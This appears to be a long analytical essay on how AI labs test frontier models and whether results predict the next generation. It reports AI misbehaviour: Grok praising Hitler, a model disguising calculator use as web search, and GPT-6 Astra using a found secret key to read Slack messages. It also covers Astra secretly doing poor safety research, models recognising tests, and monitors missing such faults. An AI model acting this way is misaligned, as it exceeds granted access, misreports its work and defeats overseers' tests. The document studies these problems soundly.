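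Google also published much more about Gemini 4 than about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its safety chiefs, Dragan and Popa, published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) on 13 October, less than two weeks after the defenders' launch. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long, covers evaluation awareness, deliberate underperformance, cheating and the monitoring of Google's own models, all subjects on which OpenAI or Anthropic had reported trouble earlier in the year. On automated research, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although AI was taking over some parts of the work. A month later, METR estimated a doubling for Anthropic.

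### xAI's system prompts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also answers questions on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised to publish its prompts and to review changes to them more strictly.

In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update that had given the chatbot bad instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts it was answering, which led it to imitate extremists. Users found both faults within hours, but only after Grok had published the offensive answers. xAI had identified the weak point in May, but its new checks on instructions did not prevent a worse failure of the same kind in July.

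xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the July posts. It had a reasonable excuse for not waiting, because it traced the fault to the instructions, which it could correct without retraining the model. But a model that a few sentences can turn into an admirer of Hitler has a weakness of its own, and better training might have made it resist such instructions.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the launch. xAI's greatest concern was biology, in which Grok 4 significantly exceeded human experts on the company's tests. Its hacking skills were also a significant step up from earlier models, although outside testers found that it could not carry out a whole attack as well as a human professional. These are the findings that a customer or a government would most want before a launch. xAI may have had them in July, but the public did not.

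The card also describes a system prompt that xAI had added, on top of safety training, to reduce many of the unwanted behaviours it had measured. This was a quick way to improve a model already on sale, but it made Grok's safety depend partly on its system prompt, which had failed in May and July.

xAI's models have since become strong competitors. In Google's July 2026 comparison, Grok 4.5 scored 64.7% on one set of programming tasks, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 63.2% and Gemini 3.6 Flash at 58.7%. Those scores are no evidence about safety either way. To show that it had learned from Grok 4, xAI would need to report the same biology and hacking tests for both models, and explain what it had changed in between.

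### Meta, from Llama to Muse Spark

Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so anyone with suitable computers could run and modify them. Its last Llama release was in April 2025, and Muse Spark followed in April 2026. This gap of about a year is far longer than those at OpenAI or Anthropic, and it gave Meta plenty of time to change its approach.

Meta's report on Muse Spark is the most extensive single document in Samadi's comparison. Meta's tests indicated that, before safeguards, the model had probably reached the company's "high" risk category for chemistry and biology. Meta then added several layers of protection and judged the remaining risk acceptable for use in its assistant, Meta AI. Samadi values separating what the model can do from what the finished product allows, but points out that this makes the evidence about the safeguards crucial. A reader needs to know how hard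 testers tried to break them and what Meta would notice after release.

In this case Meta found a danger before release and changed the safeguards on the same model. This is weaker evidence of learning between generations, because the decision rested on tests of Muse Spark and not on a problem in Llama. Meta could rely on protections around the model only because it ran the model itself. If it had published the weights, users could have run the model without the outer filters and retrained it to remove its refusals. Meta may have kept the weights private largely for commercial reasons, but doing so gave it more ways to respond to what it found in testing.

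Like Google, Meta let METR examine its internal models in early 2026, so it allowed more outside scrutiny than its public documents suggest.

### Testing Chinese models

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on METR's list, so outsiders have no published thresholds to hold them to. The companies may still test their models. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required developers to carry out security assessments of chatbots they offer to the public. These assessments mostly concern prohibited content, and companies share much of this work only with the regulator.

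The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, tests models from many developers by the same methods. In 2025 it found that no model had crossed its warning line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but that newly released models' safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion between AI agents were gradually falling. This suggests that safeguards were not keeping up with the models' capabilities. It doesn't show that developers had become more careless, because a lower score can mean that a model has become more capable.

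*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated these tests. It covered 13 models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, but none from DeepSeek. Recent reasoning models were significantly better than the previous generation at changing opinions. In hacking tests, the models quickly solved easy and moderate challenges but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they were bad at recovering from their own mistakes.

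The laboratory also tested remedies. With one kind of training, manipulation shifted a model's opinions up to 62% less. Reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection when they developed unsafe behavior from their own stored memories and tools. Developers could use these results in their next models, and the laboratory is an obvious local source of advice for Chinese developers. Only the developers' training records could show whether they used the results or followed the advice.

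### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or cut off users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Moonshot could do neither with Kimi K2, because other people have their own copies. It could stop offering the model, publish a warning or release a better version, but existing copies would still work.

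This exception matters because open models are widely used. Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, showing that open models handled about a third of its text by late 2025. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, on their own machines. Most rely on a hosting company, which can add filters and block abusive customers. But the developer doesn't control those companies, and a determined attacker can rent the hardware.

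Users can also change an open model after its developer has tested it. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest on subjects its training data did not cover if as little as 1% to 5% of that data was bad. A user could cause this deliberately or through carelessness, and the developer's test results would no longer apply.

A finding about an open model can therefore change only the next model, and that helps less than it would at a company with closed models. Honest users will mostly move to a safer successor if it is also more capable, but attackers can keep using whichever version suits them best. A safer successor doesn't reduce what attackers can already do, so the developer has to find severe dangers before it publishes the weights.

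Open weights do make it easier for outsiders to learn from a model. Anyone can test it without the company's permission and compare it with its successors years later, when a closed model would have been withdrawn. No company can redact the results, as Anthropic did with METR's. If a fault is not too dangerous, thousands of outside researchers may find it sooner than the developer would have.

Some Chinese developers also keep certain models closed. Alibaba publishes the weights of some Qwen models but not those of Qwen3-Max, and ByteDance likewise publishes the weights of only some of its Seed and Doubao models. These companies could offer a new model only through their own servers for a few months, fix the problems that users and testers find, and then publish the weights. Rivals might release comparable weights in the meantime, as they did while OpenAI was withholding GPT-2, but the developer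 could still withdraw its own model during those months.

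## How well tests of one model predicted the next

A company can learn about its next model from the current one only if the two are alike in relevant ways. General ability has risen steadily enough to allow rough forecasts a year ahead, and the frequency of common faults has been moderately predictable. But in at least one test of hacking, models went from never succeeding to always succeeding within one generation.

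### Steady trends in general ability

Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year. On 9 June 2026 the line stood at 162.0, and Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5. Epoch used Fable 5's score to draw the line, which made the match slightly closer, so the following two months are a fairer test. By mid-August the line had reached 164.5 and no model had beaten Fable 5. The best score was therefore two points, or about seven weeks, behind the line, which is quite close for a forecast about the whole industry.

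The line is much less useful for predicting a particular model's score. Epoch also calculates a range that should contain the next record-setting score nine times out of ten. In June 2026 that range ran from 158.9 to 166.9. Eight points is equivalent to nearly seven months of progress, or three to four times the typical gain from one of a company's flagship models to the next.

A trend can also change, as this one did when reasoning models arrived. Extending the earlier trend to December 2024 gives a predicted score of about 134, with a range up to about 139, but OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that month.

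*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection, that points on such an index are not units of ability. As with IQ, what a point means depends on the assumptions behind the scale, so an eight-point gain at the top may not equal one lower down. According to the essay, people also design benchmarks around existing models, so two measures that both show progress speeding up may share a flaw. If this is right, a steady trend still helps predict the next model's score but is a poor guide to what that model will be able to do.

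### The jump to Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's own version of the index, and the gain took two months instead of six. Readers of Anthropic's figures disagree about whether this broke the trend.

Anthropic's pace rose by a factor of 1.86 if the faster period began with Opus 4.5, or by a factor of 4.28, to 67 points a year, if it began with Opus 4.6. But the higher figure is based on a single step from one model to the next, so one unusually good model could produce it.

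Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which scored only one point above the company's earlier trend line, well within the normal error. Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. This suggests that Mythos Preview's gain was a one-off, perhaps because it was larger than the Opus models. A company gets such a gain once each time it moves up in model size. But Opus 4.7 came out too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much in building it, so its score is weak evidence about whether stronger models speed up work on later ones. Anthropic credited Mythos Preview's gain to human research and withheld the details.

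METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which makes it less likely that the jump was a lone outlier. But the jump looks smaller when measured against the whole industry. Epoch has no score for Mythos Preview, but a score of 162.5 on 7 April, equal to Fable 5's, would have put it three points above Epoch's line and still inside the expected range. Opus 4.6 had been two points below the line, so part of the jump was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

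That is little comfort to Anthropic's safety staff, who had to prepare for their own company's next model.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

OpenAI has tried to forecast how a new model will behave by replaying conversations that people had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

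1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use AI graders to count the known kinds.
4. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

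The fourth step makes this much better than an ordinary safety test, because outsiders can see when OpenAI was wrong. The company forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and finalised its forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although it had improved the method after the model's release. It also made forecasts for earlier models in the GPT-5 series after the fact.

Across these models, OpenAI's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. OpenAI could also compare replay with its usual tests on difficult prompts in 13 cases where the rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, and the usual tests did so in 7.

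But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. It was more accurate on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

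Williams and colleagues think the errors arose mainly because OpenAI ran the replays on different software from what real users had. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the real conditions, the largest error would have been about 2.5 times. OpenAI says it has since fixed the software. Its later finding that GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sign of calculator hacking depends on that fix, because the replays had nearly missed calculator hacking before it.

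OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disaster happened once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million would have only about a 10% chance of containing it. The method also relies on people using the new model much as they used the old one, but people bring new kinds of work to a more capable model.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

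Coding agent sessions are harder to replay than chatbot conversations because agents change files and call other services. If OpenAI let an unreleased model do this on live systems, the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. So the company has a second AI imitate the tools' responses. It gives this AI the original run, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services.

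To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed a judging model one real run and one replay and asked which was real. When the replay used a basic imitation of the tools, the judge chose it 11.6% of the time. With all the extra material, the judge chose the replay 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and Sol. Astra received 34 warnings of serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be due to chance. In one of the 34 cases, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications for a user when it found a service's secret key and used the key to read Slack messages. Minor warnings also fell, from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra, although Astra searched for passwords and similar credentials more often.

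These replays were somewhat less realistic, with the judge choosing Astra's replay over the real run 42.6% of the time. OpenAI also compared two models' replays with each other rather than a forecast with an outcome, so the GPT-5.4 study is still the better test of the method.

Real use soon showed that Astra was secretly doing poor work on safety research, a fault the forecast had missed. A larger replay would probably have missed it too, because the replays relied on an AI monitor reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this fault in real work as well. The forecast could only cover faults that its graders recognised, though it may have been right about those.

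Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method without OpenAI's private data. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using the private data. Replaying the WildChat conversations correctly identified the better of two models about 64% of the time, only modestly better than chance. But the conversations were up to three years old, and a newer public collection would probably give better results.

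### Two tests that models suddenly passed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over the network. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*.

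Some test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. But the network had strong security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find one. The result is good evidence of what the models could do, but weaker evidence of what a customer could do with them against an alert security team.

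Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". OpenAI had an earlier warning from its own tests of Astra, which it rated "Critical" for hacking before release. Sol's failures on Zero Energy would not have warned OpenAI about Astra.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments whose rules the player has to work out, changed almost as fast. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The 70.3% is the fairer comparison with March, because the other 30 points came from changing the setup. That gap also shows that testers can underestimate a model by running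 it in unsuitable software.

A smooth trend in ability can produce a sudden jump on a single test. Suppose an attack takes 40 steps and fails if any step fails, and each new model is half as likely as the previous one to fail at any given step.

| Model | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 0.01% |
| Second | 90% | 1.5% |
| Third | 95% | 13% |
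| Fourth | 97.5% | 36% |
| Fifth | 98.75% | 60% |

If testers gave each model ten attempts and recorded only complete attacks, they would probably see no successes from the first two models, one from the third and six from the fifth. If they counted completed steps instead, they would see steady progress from the start and could estimate when complete attacks would begin to succeed.

This probably explains only part of what happened with Zero Energy. For the chance of a complete attack to rise from 1.5% to 90% in one generation, the failure rate at each step would have to fall from 10% to about 0.25%, a fortyfold improvement. Astra may also have become better at recovering from mistakes, so that a failed step no longer ruined the attack. Sol had shown some of the necessary skill by solving some of the challenges in a separate, broader test by the security company Irregular.

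Recording how far a model gets, as well as whether it finishes, is useful to testers because a test that no model has completed may be one that the next generation completes every time.

### Tests that became too easy

METR combines success and failure on many tasks into one trend, using a method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve that relates task length to a model's chance of completing the task. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

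This trend has also sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calculates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best model would reach about 32 hours by the end of the year at the old rate, or about 95 hours at the new one.

Even people who follow these measurements closely have guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes its author's earlier forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24 hours.

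The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain because Opus 4.6 could do nearly all of METR's tasks. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. A company could release several flagships within that interval without METR being able to tell confidently which was the most capable.

METR had just tried to fix this. In late January, its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the estimates for existing models, but Opus 4.6 came out a week later. METR accepted in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that it would need much longer tasks. Those are expensive because somebody has to design a task that might take an expert a week and then find out how long it really takes. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues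 were still reporting that progress had become harder to measure.

The makers of hacking tests have the same trouble. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI has since built a series of harder simulations, and the Astra models solved the hardest, Zero Energy, the first time AISI tried them on it. Zero Energy took five months to build. At its recent pace, OpenAI releases nearly three generations of models in that time, so anyone who starts building a hard test when one flagship comes out has to guess what the third flagship after it will be able to do.

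Fresh problems can work better than harder ones when a model may have seen the old problems in training. After Astra scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench, OpenAI replaced the problems with 20 serious flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. On the new version, Astra took control far more often than Sol and used much less text to do it. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. However, 20 problems is a small sample, and later models may have seen these in training too.

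### Models that recognise a test

A company can replace a test that has become too easy, but a model's awareness of being tested affects results on new tests too. This awareness makes comparisons between model generations especially unreliable because newer models tend to recognise tests more often.

Suppose two models each misbehave in 20% of cases when they think a situation is real and 2% when they suspect a test. The older one suspects a test 10% of the time, so it misbehaves in 18.2% of test runs. The newer one suspects a test half the time, so it misbehaves in 11%. Its developer would report that it misbehaves about 40% less often than the older model, although users would see no change.

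The real rates can be even higher. The UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. At that rate, researchers can hardly check results by looking only at runs where the model did not consider this, because just 20 of 500 runs would be left. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that help people oversee models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it warned about this in May.

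Replaying real conversations is the most promising remedy so far. Williams and colleagues compared real conversations, replays, and ordinary tests, all using GPT-5.2.

| Sign of awareness in GPT-5.2 | Real use | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When asked, a second copy said it was a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model wrote that its alignment was being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
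| The model reasoned about how people would grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Ordinary tests were easy to spot because of features such as exam-style questions. The second copy also mistook some real conversations for tests, mostly when users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. Replays avoid the usual clues because a real person wrote the user's messages.

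The remedy worked less clearly for Astra. In the coding replays, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. Astra may have detected something false about the imitated tools, or its reasoning may show suspicion of tests more often in any setting. The second explanation fits OpenAI's finding that models reasoned about being graded or watched almost equally often in real use and in replay.

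When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had written that it suspected a test, Astra still received 57% fewer serious warnings than Sol, so written suspicion does not explain the improvement. Astra has unusual control over what it writes in its reasoning, so suspicion it left unwritten still could. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, this would require Astra to recognise tests at least as often as Sol and be willing to leave that out of its reasoning.

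The same critic points out that Astra's rate of attacks fell to zero on tests resembling the Hugging Face break-in, but that it improved only two- or threefold in realistic office work. The critic is right that the most dramatic result shouldn't be used to predict everyday behaviour. But the smaller figure comes from runs in which both models had instructions about when to ask for permission. Without those instructions, the rate of unwanted outcomes fell more than fivefold, from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra, so the model itself had probably improved a good deal in ordinary work too.

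Of OpenAI's other checks, monitoring internal use is the least affected by evaluation awareness, because the work is real and the model has less reason to suspect a test. But this monitoring can start only after the company has built the model and given it to its staff.
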